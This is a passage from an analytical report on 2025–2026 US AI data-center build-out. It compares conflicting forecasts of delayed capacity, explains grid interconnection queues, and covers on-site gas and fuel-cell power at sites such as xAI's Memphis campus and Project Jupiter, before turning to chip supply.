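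The national supply of electricity had to grow much less than AI capacity did. US data centers used 177–192 TWh in 2024, by the electricity industry's estimate, and more than 200 TWh in 2025. The increase of perhaps 10–25 TWh equals 1–3 GW of average demand. Epoch estimates that a year's new solar panels provide about 8 GW of usable supply. That would have covered the growth, though not necessarily in the right places or at the hours of highest demand.

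The balance looks worse in the region that includes Northern Virginia. Crosier and colleagues report that PJM, the region's grid operator, raised its forecast of demand for 2028–29 by roughly 2 GW, mostly because of data centers. PJM's July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW of new resources for 2028–29. A region can add data centers for a while by using up its spare capacity, so growth in 2025 and 2026 does not show that PJM could support the same growth in 2028.

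### The forecast for 2027

In *Datacenters 2027* (October 2026), Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel forecast that the world would add 50 GW of data-center capacity in 2027, which they said was about as much as it had built in total by the end of 2024.

Satellite images support a good part of SemiAnalysis's forecast. They show more than 24 GW at 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction, most of them over half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already in place outside. The rest of the forecast depends on several hundred smaller sites. Brad Gerstner, the investor who interviewed Nadella in 2025, expected only about 25 GW, an estimate SemiAnalysis called a hunch. The 40 campuses alone would nearly reach that total, so he would be right only if many of them were late or almost nothing else opened.

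SemiAnalysis's short-term forecasts have been accurate. Over six months, its forecasts of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for rented sites. A forecast for all of 2027 leaves more time for things to go wrong. SpaceX, for example, aimed to add about 13 GW in 2027 but had 3.6 GW under construction in early November (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026, *Elon Is Doing It Again*).

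Less than four weeks after the 50 GW forecast, SemiAnalysis cut its separate forecasts for AI chips. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that the firm left its 2026 forecast almost unchanged but lowered forecast spending on chips in 2027 by 19% and the power those chips would need by about a third. Most of the reduction for 2030 came from expecting future chips to draw less power. The firm made the overall revision mainly because of slower revenue growth at AI companies and more cautious investors, and less because of delays to 5.8 GW of US capacity after the midterm elections.

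### What fast growth leaves open

Limited power can slow the growth of data-center capacity even when capacity doubles every year. Doubling annually from 3 GW at the end of 2023 gives 24 GW at the end of 2026, but if companies could have multiplied capacity by 2.5 each year with unlimited power, they would have had 47 GW by then.

Fast growth rules out the stronger claims. Power did not stop the build-out in 2025 or 2026, and it did not hold US AI growth to 47% a year unless the 2023 starting point was much too low. But the IEA, in the same release that reports the surge in electricity use, says that bottlenecks in turbines, transformers, grid connections and advanced chips are limiting how fast data centers can expand. Vincent (2026), writing in *Reports* in August, also found in three industry studies that construction was still accelerating, though shortages of power and workers, and local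 opposition, were hindering it.

A slowdown would be just as hard to interpret. According to 456X Semi-AI, tighter financing had slowed work on land, power and buildings, mostly at projects without a hyperscaler behind them. A capacity chart would show those projects with less power than planned, but the shortfall would have been caused by a lack of money.

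## Planned projects and how many slipped

Capacity totals show what developers built, but not what they had planned or what delayed them. Analysts track plans and delays in databases of individual projects and their announced opening dates. In 2026, two firms that sell such research disagreed about whether half of that year's US data centers were late.

### Where "half" came from

Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, published the original estimate on February 24, 2026. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) predicted that 30–50% of the capacity announced worldwide for 2026 would probably not open that year. Sightline Climate (2026) was tracking 777 data centers larger than 50 MW announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling 16 GW, were due in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction. The other 11 GW had only been announced, although building usually takes 12–18 months.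 In 2025, 26% of the capacity due was late.

Even so, Sightline predicted a record year. If 30–50% of the 16 GW slipped, 8–11 GW would still open, compared with the nearly 6 GW it counted for 2025. Wang made the same point in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Outright cancellations were rare. Latitude Media (2026) reported that Sightline had found only nine.

Bloomberg cited Sightline's US figures in an April 1 article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. About 12 GW of data center capacity was due in 2026, and about 5 GW of it was under construction. Bloomberg linked the delays to shortages of transformers, batteries and switchgear (the equipment that controls and protects circuits). According to Techstrong.it's summary of the argument, these parts make up less than 10% of a data center's cost but can stop the whole project. Sightline had blamed power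 constraints and local opposition as well as equipment.

Other outlets simplified this further. Tom's Hardware ran a headline that half of planned US data center builds "have been delayed or canceled", presenting a forecast for one year as something that had already happened across all planned projects. Slashdot repeated the claim in *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Have Been Delayed or Canceled*, though the text it quoted called electrical parts only "one major reason". At the end of June, *Power Is the First AI Policy* (Kennedy, 2026) cited delays or cancellations to nearly half of the 12 GW as fact and named power hardware as the bottleneck.

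### SemiAnalysis's reply

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) responded for SemiAnalysis on June 18 in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They wrote that their forecasts for the end of 2026 had changed by less than 5% in six months, and they made two criticisms of Sightline's figures.

They argued first that Sightline had missed much of the construction. According to their satellite images, the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW at their own sites. A separate count in Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) supports them, putting US additions in 2025 at 8.5 GW, compared with Sightline's 6 GW. Sightline's list leaves out smaller sites and any that developers announced before 2024.

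They also objected that most of the capacity counted as delayed had never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. A new developer can announce a gigawatt campus without a customer, financing or equipment. SemiAnalysis treats a project as past this risky stage only when it has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and permits. It assigns most of the rest to 2028 or later. Knuhtsen and colleagues described a Texas project that had promised 50 MW in 2026 but that some public estimates counted as 1.2 GW for that year. They did not show that Sightline had made this mistake, and Sightline was itself warning that many announced projects would be late.

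The two firms therefore agreed about many of the doubtful projects and disagreed mainly about how much capacity was planned in total. If half of Sightline's 12 GW slipped, 6 GW would be late. SemiAnalysis expected 21 GW to open in the United States in 2026. Adding the late 6 GW to that would give 27 GW of planned capacity, of which 22% would be late, rather than half.

The steadiness of SemiAnalysis's forecast is weaker evidence than it seems. A forecast that excludes doubtful projects will not change when they fail, and sites that open early can make up for late ones. A forecast can also stay the same for six months and be wrong the whole time.

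Both firms had a commercial interest in what they reported. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors, technology companies and equipment makers, and it gains if those customers distrust cheaper estimates. Sightline renamed itself Currence in June and launched a product that scores whether announced projects are real, which is worth more if many projects are not.

In *The IPO boom is back, baby! #300*, a letter about the firm's new name, founders Zou and Taylor called power the bottleneck and estimated that developers would never build roughly half of the announced US capacity. This claim differs from the one about 2026, and SemiAnalysis might well accept it. In late July, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that Currence's outlook still had 777 projects, with 5 GW of the 2026 capacity under construction. These were the February figures, so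 they did not address the objection that Sightline had missed sites.

### Counts from later in 2026

Some lateness is normal. Goldman Sachs, using a database that combines official announcements, permits and satellite images, found that about 72% of data centers due within the next four quarters had historically opened on time. The 28% that did not is close to Sightline's figure for 2025. In May 2026 Goldman expected delays to get worse, with only 60% of the capacity due over the next year arriving on time.

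After allowing for this, Goldman still expected 11.5 GW to open in the last three quarters of 2026. With the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter, the year's total would be 13.7 GW, about 60% more than in 2025. If both firms counted the same sites in the same way, developers would have to add 6.3 GW a quarter after March to reach SemiAnalysis's 21 GW, compared with 3.8 GW a quarter to reach Goldman's total.

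SynMax, which analyzes satellite images, found signs of delay at 40% of sites. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reported that projects involving Microsoft and OpenAI would miss their deadlines by more than three months, though the companies denied it. Delays at these companies' projects would be harder to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's view that unrealistic plans by newcomers account for most of the supposed delays.

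But a three-month delay may have little effect on a year-end total. If projects are due evenly through the year, it would push only those due in the last quarter into the next year. Three-month delays at 40% of sites would then leave about 10% of the year's capacity missing on December 31. Six-month delays would leave 20% missing.

Several of the 2026 estimates are close to half, but they measure different things. The earliest in the table is from the Uptime Institute, which *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* (Robb, 2026) reported in January.

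| Estimate | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime Institute | All planned data centers | Half will not go ahead as planned |
| Sightline | Capacity due worldwide in 2026, at sites over 50 MW | 30–50% late |
| Goldman Sachs | US capacity due within a year | About 40% late |
| SynMax | US construction sites | 40% show possible delays |
| Currence, formerly Sightline | All announced US capacity | Roughly half never opens |

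Counts from the autumn did not settle the dispute. 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, cited a Financial Times report that at least 47 large US projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval during 2026. That count can't be turned into a rate without the number of projects under way. In October, Industrial Info Resources acknowledged the delays in *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* but found that developers were starting new projects rapidly. Testing Sightline's forecast would require checking which sites on its list from the start of 2026 were open at the end of the year.

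The evidence of delay is stronger for 2027. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026) gives IIR Energy's estimate that about 37 GW was due that year. As of August 4, 2026, developers had not begun clearing land for about 20 GW of it. The median project takes about 18 months from the start of land clearing, so at that pace a site started the next day would open in February 2028. SynMax expected only a little over 20 GW to be completed in 2027. That would be more than twice the 8.5 GW that Goldman counted for 2025 and about the same as SemiAnalysis expected for 2026.

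### Why queues exaggerate demand

Grid operators keep their own list of planned projects, called the large-load queue, which is even less reliable as a forecast. In April 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests, compared with the state's record demand of about 85 GW. Data centers made up more than 87% of the requests, or about 357 GW, up from the 143.5 GW that Works in Progress gives for October 2025.

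Developers could not have paid for all 357 GW of planned data centers. At $30 billion per gigawatt, they would cost almost $11 trillion, about 16 times the $650 billion that Techstrong.it says US technology companies were spending on AI infrastructure in 2026.

Duplicate requests are one reason for the excess. A developer that wants a single 500 MW campus may not know which utility can connect it first, so it applies to five. Together the five queues contain 2.5 GW of requests for 500 MW of real demand. When one utility makes a good offer, the developer withdraws the other four applications. A database may then record 2 GW of cancellations, even though the developer is building everything it wanted.

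Other requests are speculative. A landowner may apply before finding a customer because land with a grid connection sells for more. According to Works in Progress, developers file more speculative requests when they have to wait longer and know less about the cost, and those requests lengthen the wait further.

Knuhtsen and colleagues judged 311 GW of the 357 GW of data center requests in Texas to be "phantom" demand. They based this on SemiAnalysis's own project tracking, which outsiders cannot fully check. If they are right, the real demand is about 46 GW, which is more than half of the state's record peak, and Texas could still struggle to serve it.

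Proposed projects that never get built can also delay real ones. Before connecting a large user, the operator models how the new load would affect the grid and identifies which lines or substations would need upgrades. Studies for later applicants assume that those upgrades will exist, so if the first applicant drops out, the operator may have to redo those studies.

A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, makes speculative requests harder. Applicants must show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for the study, and agree to cut their power use at certain times. The fee is trivial for a $30 billion campus, so the proof of site control probably does more to deter applicants from filing in many places at once. Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that speculative filings had begun to slow, but they gave no figures, and data center requests had more than doubled in the six months to April. Other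 grids have raised deposits or required developers to disclose duplicate requests.

Signed agreements are a better guide than requests to how much will be built. Business Report counts about 600 GW of proposed US data centers still looking for power, and 183 GW with signed construction or supply agreements with utilities. Even the 183 GW would take more than 13 years to build at the pace Goldman expected for 2026. Similarly, CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) reports that only 33% of the 241 GW tracked by Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, was under active development, or about 80 GW.

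A drop in announced projects is an unreliable sign of a drop in construction. Munis (2026) reported that developers added 25 GW to Wood Mackenzie's pipeline in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter. Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026) cites figures from the real estate firm CBRE showing that construction in the same period fell only about 6% from a year earlier. By the first half of 2026, CBRE was reporting record construction.

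Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reported an estimate that the November midterm elections had put 191 GW of planned capacity at new risk, mainly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The elections threaten much less capacity than that if developers were never going to build most of it.

### What caused the delays

The evidence for why projects were late is weaker than the evidence that they were late. Works in Progress cites a survey in which power developers named transmission line construction as the leading cause of delay, but it doesn't give the survey's sample size, question wording or sponsor. The respondents build power plants rather than data centers, so their answers support the claim that electricity is hard to deliver but don't show how often a finished data center had to wait for it.

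Most other accounts are analysts' judgments, and they disagree. Goldman Sachs calls shortages of supplies and labor the most common causes of delays. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) adds local opposition. Business Report names access to electricity as the biggest obstacle. The Financial Times article that 정 summarized blamed problems with power, permits and the growing burden of financing.

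Part of the disagreement is about labels. If a substation is late because its transformer hasn't arrived, one analyst may call this a power problem and another a supply-chain problem. Both mean that electricity is being delivered slowly, not that there are too few power plants. But "supply chain" can also cover a late cooling unit, which has nothing to do with the grid.

Knuhtsen and colleagues accept that electrical equipment was scarce. The wait for one small component of large transformers was three to five years, and several major manufacturers had sold their main products three to four years ahead. But experienced companies reserve equipment before construction starts and pay in advance to keep their place in line. Some also buy from Chinese manufacturers. Bloomberg blamed the shortage on dependence on China, but Knuhtsen and colleagues credit these manufacturers with easing it.

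Hyperscalers can outbid smaller and newer developers for transformers, which helps explain why Wang found the worst delays among those developers. When this happens, the smaller developer's project slips but the hyperscaler's opens, so total capacity may be no lower. A database of late projects is more likely to record the delay than the opening. Still, as with turbines, outbidding another buyer does not increase the total supply.

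Local opposition was also growing. The research firm Data Center Watch found as much of it in the first three months of 2026 as in all of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that it mostly stops speculative projects and rarely delays well-funded ones already under way. A project that is refused a permit has not been stopped by a shortage of electricity, although residents often object because they expect grid upgrades to raise their bills.

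None of these analysts names late chips as the main cause, but their records would mostly not show a chip shortage. Trackers follow permits, buildings and cooling equipment, so a finished hall that is waiting for servers can count as open. Vacancy figures have the same weakness, because a leased hall without chips does not count as vacant. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reported that only 1.4% of data center space in the main US markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, which shows that tenants wanted almost all the space available.

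## How individual sites got power

Project databases record that a data center is late but rarely record which input arrived last, a detail that histories of individual sites often include. Some of the fastest developers opened their data centers before they had the grid connection that others were waiting for.

### Connecting to the grid

Works in Progress describes roughly the same process on every major US grid:

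1. The developer of a power plant or data center files a request with the grid operator or utility, which usually handles requests in order of arrival.
2. Engineers add the project to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines and transformers that it would overload.
3. The operator estimates the cost of the necessary upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
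4. The operator designs the physical connection and quotes a price for it. If the developer accepts, they sign an interconnection agreement.
5. The utility builds the upgrades.

Suppose a substation can carry another 500 MW. The first applicant wants 600 MW, so the operator asks it to pay $60 million for an upgrade that adds 1,000 MW. The next applicant wants 700 MW. The operator studies that request assuming the upgrade will exist, finds 900 MW of room, and charges the applicant nothing for upgrades. If the first applicant then withdraws, nobody builds the upgrade, and 700 MW no longer fits. The operator has to repeat the study and may ask the second applicant for the $60 million. If the second applicant also leaves, the applicants behind it in the queue may need new studies too.

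Repeat studies are common because developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests they have filed since 2000. In one extreme case, a repeat study raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running. Many grid operators now study projects in groups and divide the cost of shared upgrades, which makes each withdrawal less disruptive, but the backlog has kept growing.

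### How long data centers wait

The best-known figure for the wait is the median for power plants, which rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Data centers go through a separate queue, so this wait affects them only indirectly, by delaying the plants that might supply them.

Most available figures for data centers come from the most crowded places. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by the project-tracking firm Cleanview, gives the same seven-year maximum wait for Northern Virginia as CSIS. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas. In central Ohio, the utility AEP Ohio signed no new data center agreements between March 2023 and July 2025 while it studied how to serve 30 GW of expected demand.

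Developers who secured power early did much better. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that the large data centers that opened in 2024 and 2025 had arranged their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. At the end of 2025, every major AI cluster outside Elon Musk's companies ran on grid power. But by then Texas was receiving requests for tens of gigawatts each month, and it had approved just over 1 GW in the previous year.

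A signed agreement does not guarantee the date either. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes a common case in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. Utilities often pay no penalty for such delays. Agreements signed by power plant developers are also unreliable. Since 2020, developers in PJM, the grid that includes Northern Virginia, have abandoned about 24 GW of plants after signing.

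Texas has tried to make partial connections more useful. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, a data center that needs 1,000 MW can, for example, connect if it promises never to draw more than 100 MW from the grid and generates the rest itself.

### Generating power on site

A data center that generates its own power can open without waiting for the utility to connect it. Analysts call this behind-the-meter power, because the electricity never passes through the meter between the site and the grid. Most developers who choose it plan to connect to the grid later and keep the generators as backup.

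Almost all of this equipment runs on natural gas. The table gives the waits that Pandey and colleagues reported at the end of 2025.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Wait for delivery | Time to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine derived from a jet engine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial gas turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | Weeks for small, truck-mounted units |
| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for larger types |
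| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | Depends mainly on one maker, Bloom Energy | Weeks |
| Large turbine plant that also uses its waste heat | Hundreds of MW | 2028 or later | 24–30 months |

The large plants use fuel most efficiently but take longest to get, so data center developers have mostly bought smaller machines. Developers can also avoid the wait for new equipment by renting existing truck-mounted generators. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that by September 2026, turbine makers' earliest open slots were after 2030 because data centers were competing with utilities for turbines. Data center orders had shifted heavily toward piston engines, which utilities buy in smaller numbers.

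A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a 200 MW data center with 26 engines of 11 MW each. It runs 23 at about 80% of their maximum and keeps three in reserve for repairs and breakdowns. In Shackelford County, Texas, a campus with 1.4 GW of IT capacity will have 2.3 GW of engines. The extra capacity is mostly for cooling on the hottest days and partly for spares. Estimating how many chips a site can run from its generating capacity alone would therefore give too high a number.

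Batteries handle changes in power demand that are too fast for turbines. The power that AI training uses can jump or drop within a fraction of a second. At xAI's first Memphis site, demand swung by 10–20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings. These batteries typically store only two to four hours of electricity, so they cannot replace the generators for long.

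### Air permits and gas supply

Regulators judge a plant by its potential to emit, meaning the pollution it would produce if it ran at full power all year. A gas turbine plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant must usually pass a full federal review, which can add years. At an illustrative rate of 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kWh, a plant of about 259 MW would reach 250 tons. The threshold can be much lower in areas that already have unhealthy air, such as Dallas and Houston, where it is 25 tons.

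A developer can stay below the limit by accepting a legal cap on fuel or operating hours, though a data center that needs power all day can't cut either by much. Fuel cells emit far less nitrogen oxide because they convert gas to electricity without burning it. In Texas, a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant got its air permit in 26 days for a $900 fee. Holbrook and colleagues caution that a project with such a permit may still lack a customer, money or gas.

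The United States has plenty of gas, but a site needs enough reserved capacity on a pipeline to get it. In Texas, developers can often build their own pipeline and need approval mainly from one state agency, although a landowner who refuses to sell can force them to change the route. Pipelines that need federal approval take longer. A 13-mile line that will feed new power plants for Meta's Louisiana campus is scheduled to take 19 months from application to first gas.

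The size of a gas contract can indicate how much of a proposed plant is likely to be built soon. The developers of Nexus Hubbard, a Texas campus, have applied for an air permit for 5,230 MW of generation, but their gas contract would support only about 750 MW.

### Memphis: chips before the grid

When xAI's Colossus data center opened in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. At 1,700 W per chip, that is enough for about 4,700 H100s, less than 5% of the 100,000 that xAI was installing. The company began bringing in truck-mounted gas generators in June and started the first chips by early September. It eventually installed 422 MW of turbines.

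At Colossus, the full grid connection came last, but xAI could run its chips before then. After the utility finished the upgrades, xAI could use the grid as its main supply and generators as backup.

xAI's second site, Colossus 2, is in Memphis too, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border. The company put the power plant on the other side, in Southaven, so that Mississippi would handle the air permit. The state allowed the turbines to run for up to 12 months without one, on the grounds that they were temporary. Opponents have challenged that exemption in federal court. In March 2026, Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

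By then xAI had been adding turbines for months. Using satellite images, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 27 turbines with about 495 MW of capacity in February 2026 and 69 with more than 1.2 GW in July. The July turbines averaged about 18 MW each, compared with 29 MW in the permitted design, which suggests that many of them were smaller, temporary units.

The main harm to neighbors is air pollution. At the illustrative emission rate above, 1.2 GW of turbines running all year would release about 1,160 tons of nitrogen oxides, more than four times the threshold for a full federal review. Actual emissions depend on the plant's pollution controls and how hard it runs. Finding out how much residents are breathing would require measuring the air nearby.

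Southaven shows that a company with enough money can add about 700 MW of generation in five months when the state allows it. Companies elsewhere may not be able to do the same, because few states would let them run hundreds of megawatts of turbines for a year without an air permit.

### Abilene and Virginia: two uses of on-site power

The developer Crusoe is building the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI and Oracle, with a planned draw of 1.2 GW. Pandey and colleagues included it among the clusters that ran on grid power in late 2025. Crusoe ordered its first ten gas turbines in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025. In January 2026 it completed a 360 MW on-site plant with ten turbines from two manufacturers.

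These turbines could supply at most 30% of the planned draw, and less if Crusoe keeps a few in reserve. They let OpenAI begin large training runs before the full grid connection was ready. So the full grid connection is the last input to arrive at Abilene as well, and the turbines are supposed to become backup once it does.

Crusoe also ordered 1.2 GW of turbines from Boom Supersonic, which was developing passenger jets and had never sold a generator. According to Thomas, the deal grew out of a conversation Boom's chief executive had with Sam Altman and Cully Cavness of Crusoe, in which the buyers said they had already bought every turbine they could get and still had GPUs without electricity. Besides Nadella's remark, this is one of the few specific reports of AI chips left without electricity. But it is secondhand, doesn't give the number of chips, and also serves to justify buying turbines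 from Boom.

The first Boom turbines are due in 2027. If the chips really were waiting for power in late 2025, Crusoe and OpenAI would need another source long before the turbines arrive, or the chips would lose much of their value.

The utility told Vantage Data Centers that it could not connect a smaller site in Sterling, Virginia, to the grid for many years. Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines with a combined capacity of 132 MW and, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, has generated all of the site's electricity since September 2025. Some residents a few hundred feet away compare the noise to jet engines. Vantage still plans to connect to the grid eventually.

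### New Mexico: buildings without power

STACK Infrastructure is developing Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico with 1.3 GW of IT capacity, for Oracle and OpenAI. The project has had trouble with its air permit and its gas supply.

In November 2025 the developers applied to build two gas plants, splitting the generation into two applications, each with a cap just below the 250-ton limit. One plant could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developers proposed to hold it to 248.9. State regulators replied that they could not enforce a cap so close to the limit. The developers lowered it to 245 tons, and the regulators accepted the applications for review. After 7,155 public comments, the state decided to hold a hearing. One application left the choice of turbines open because it depended on what the developers could buy.

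In April 2026 they withdrew both applications and switched to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year. Oracle announced in early June that it had applied for the new permit (Lopez, 2026, *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions*). Opposition continued, partly because fuel cells still release carbon dioxide. In July, D’Ammassa (2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*) put the campus's projected greenhouse gas emissions at 10.1 million tons a year, twice those of Albuquerque.

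The fuel cells also need gas, and no pipeline reaches the site. The developers contracted for about 400,000 million BTU a day, the amount the fuel cells would use at full output. The pipeline company had agreed to deliver it by August 15, 2026. But in March the state refused to let the line cross its land, and in May federal regulators moved the application from a fast process to a full review. The state land commissioner refused again in July, citing environmental concerns and the small revenue (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). The August deadline passed before the company had an approved route.

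The pipeline company's new target was February 1, 2027. Holbrook and colleagues doubted the company would meet it, because federal regulators had not approved any comparable pipeline that quickly. In October the state's attorney general called the federal review inadequate (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review of proposed Project Jupiter gas*). The same month, Gentin (2026) reported in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* that Oracle might bring in gas by road. If each truck carried 500 million BTU, full output would take 800 deliveries a day, so trucks could probably support only the first part of the campus.

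The state supreme court had paused the air permit case in August. In mid-September it unanimously let the case resume (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). In November the developers joined the state in asking for a later hearing. By then the campus had buildings that still lacked power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality*).

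This is the clearest case here of power arriving last. The buildings were up but still lacked a permit and a gas pipeline, and more generation on the public grid or a larger supply of turbines would not have helped at that point. However, there is no evidence that Oracle had chips ready to install, and a company that knows its gas will be late can send its chips elsewhere.

Forecasts for the site have also shifted. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. A week later, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted no power before 2029. By September, Holbrook and colleagues at the same firm expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028. Even the revised schedule requires a lot of equipment relative to Bloom's output. In mid-2026, Bloom was making only about 1 GW of fuel cells a year and planned to double that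 by the end of the year.

### Denton and New Jersey: other reasons for delay

Core Scientific, a data center developer, told investors in late 2024 that it would start delivering space to the AI cloud company CoreWeave by mid-2025. Its sites included a large one in Denton, Texas. The company later promised 250 MW by the end of 2025 and blamed delays on permits, weather, construction and the redesign that Nvidia's GB200 systems required.

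Satellite images from late October 2025 show several buildings in Denton with no chillers, the machines that cool the water for the servers. CoreWeave could not have run its chips there at that point, even with a perfect grid connection. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed, but that would be an equipment failure rather than a shortage of electricity.

The cloud company Nebius had a similar problem at its campus in Vineland, New Jersey. In March 2025 the campus's developer, DataOne, promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. Suppliers delivered some equipment late, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took much longer than putting up the building. About 25 MW was ready in October. In mid-December, workers were still installing the chillers for the next 25 MW, and the first 50 MW was probably not complete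 until January or February 2026.

Ten or eleven months is still a short time to build a 50 MW data center, so the site was late mostly because the four months originally promised were too few. A tracker that compared the site with its announced schedule would correctly record it as late, but that wouldn't show whether the grid had delayed it.

Power did become a problem for the next phases in New Jersey. Microsoft had agreed to pay $17.4 billion over five years for computing at the site, to be delivered in nine parts. Seven of them depended on a 400 MW gas plant that was due in 2026 but had trouble getting an air permit. In May 2026, Nebius signed a ten-year agreement with Bloom for 328 MW of fuel cells, which Holbrook and colleagues describe as a response to the permit delays. Although cooling was the last input to arrive for the first 50 MW, power will probably be the last for most of the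 later phases.

### How many sites could do the same

The cases above show that a late pipeline can leave buildings without power and that on-site turbines can power a large cluster before the grid does, but not how often either happens. Analysts write about these sites because they are unusually large, fast or troubled, while a data center that gets grid power on schedule attracts little attention.

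Thomas counted about 90 GW of on-site generation planned at 59 US data centers as of mid-2026, but only 2 GW was running. Another 1.1 GW was under construction, and about 32 GW had permits. The rest had only been announced or was in early planning.

xAI had 1.5 GW of the 2 GW in operation, and Abilene and Sterling had the rest, so the strategy had worked at a large scale for only a few developers. Thomas expected about 3 GW to be operating by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027. The lower figure assumes that many projects have delays like those in New Mexico and New Jersey.

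SemiAnalysis was more optimistic. The subtitle of its *US Grid Constraints* (June 2026) raises the possibility of more than 40 GW of data centers with on-site power by 2028. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from that year on, because they think the grid cannot keep up. They expect yearly additions of US data centers to quadruple between 2026 and 2030, to 84 GW. They estimate that the grid gains barely 15 GW a year of capacity that operators can count on at peak hours, and factories and other users need some of that. They calculate that the grid's spare capacity, after allowing for peak demand and reserves, will run out by 2027.

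On-site power would have to grow about 3.7-fold each year to go from 3 GW at the end of 2026 to 40 GW by the end of 2028. Even if it reached Thomas's upper figure of 13 GW at the end of 2027, it would have to triple in 2028.

The equipment for on-site generation may be available. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders for AI data centers, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. If every site needed the same proportion of spare engines as the one in Shackelford County, 75 GW would support about 46 GW of IT capacity. But some of those machines may arrive after 2028. Buyers have also ordered turbines for projects that later failed, and some bought them without having a site.

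The 40 GW figure also depends on data centers making little use of flexible load. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues accept Norris and colleagues' finding that flexible load could free tens of gigawatts, but they doubt that contracts and regulations will change soon enough. If they do change in time, developers will need fewer turbines than SemiAnalysis projects. Otherwise, most new US computing from 2028 will depend on developers repeating what xAI did in Memphis, in states that may not give them the same permits.

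## Chip and memory supply

People who predicted that power would be the first constraint on AI growth also expected chips to stop being the main limit. By 2026 that expectation looked doubtful, because SemiAnalysis, which had identified data centers as the limit two years earlier, was describing a shortage of silicon.

### How the shortage moved

In 2023 and 2024, the step that most limited AI chip production was advanced packaging, in which TSMC joins processors to their memory. According to analysts' estimates collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC could package 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later, and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase in two years.

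As packaging capacity grew, buyers such as Nadella began to say that power and buildings were the problem, but chips were still not plentiful. In October 2025, the month Nadella mentioned his unused chips, TSMC described its AI capacity as very tight in both wafer production and packaging, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*. Some companies were therefore short of powered buildings while TSMC could not fill all its orders.

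Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote in the March SemiAnalysis article *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that the main constraint had moved from packaging and data-center power to silicon. They said hyperscalers would spend even more if more chips were available. They also tried to rent a small cluster from every specialized AI cloud company they knew and found everything booked. A lack of powered buildings would also leave nothing to rent, so their estimates of wafer and memory supply are better evidence of a chip shortage.

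### The competition for N3 wafers

Chipmakers print processors on silicon wafers, then cut the wafers into separate chips, called dies. Until 2026, phones and personal computers used most of the output of N3, TSMC's family of 3-nanometer processes. Then, at about the same time, Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 moved to N3, which AMD was already using. Rubin systems also need N3 wafers for their central processors and some of their networking chips.

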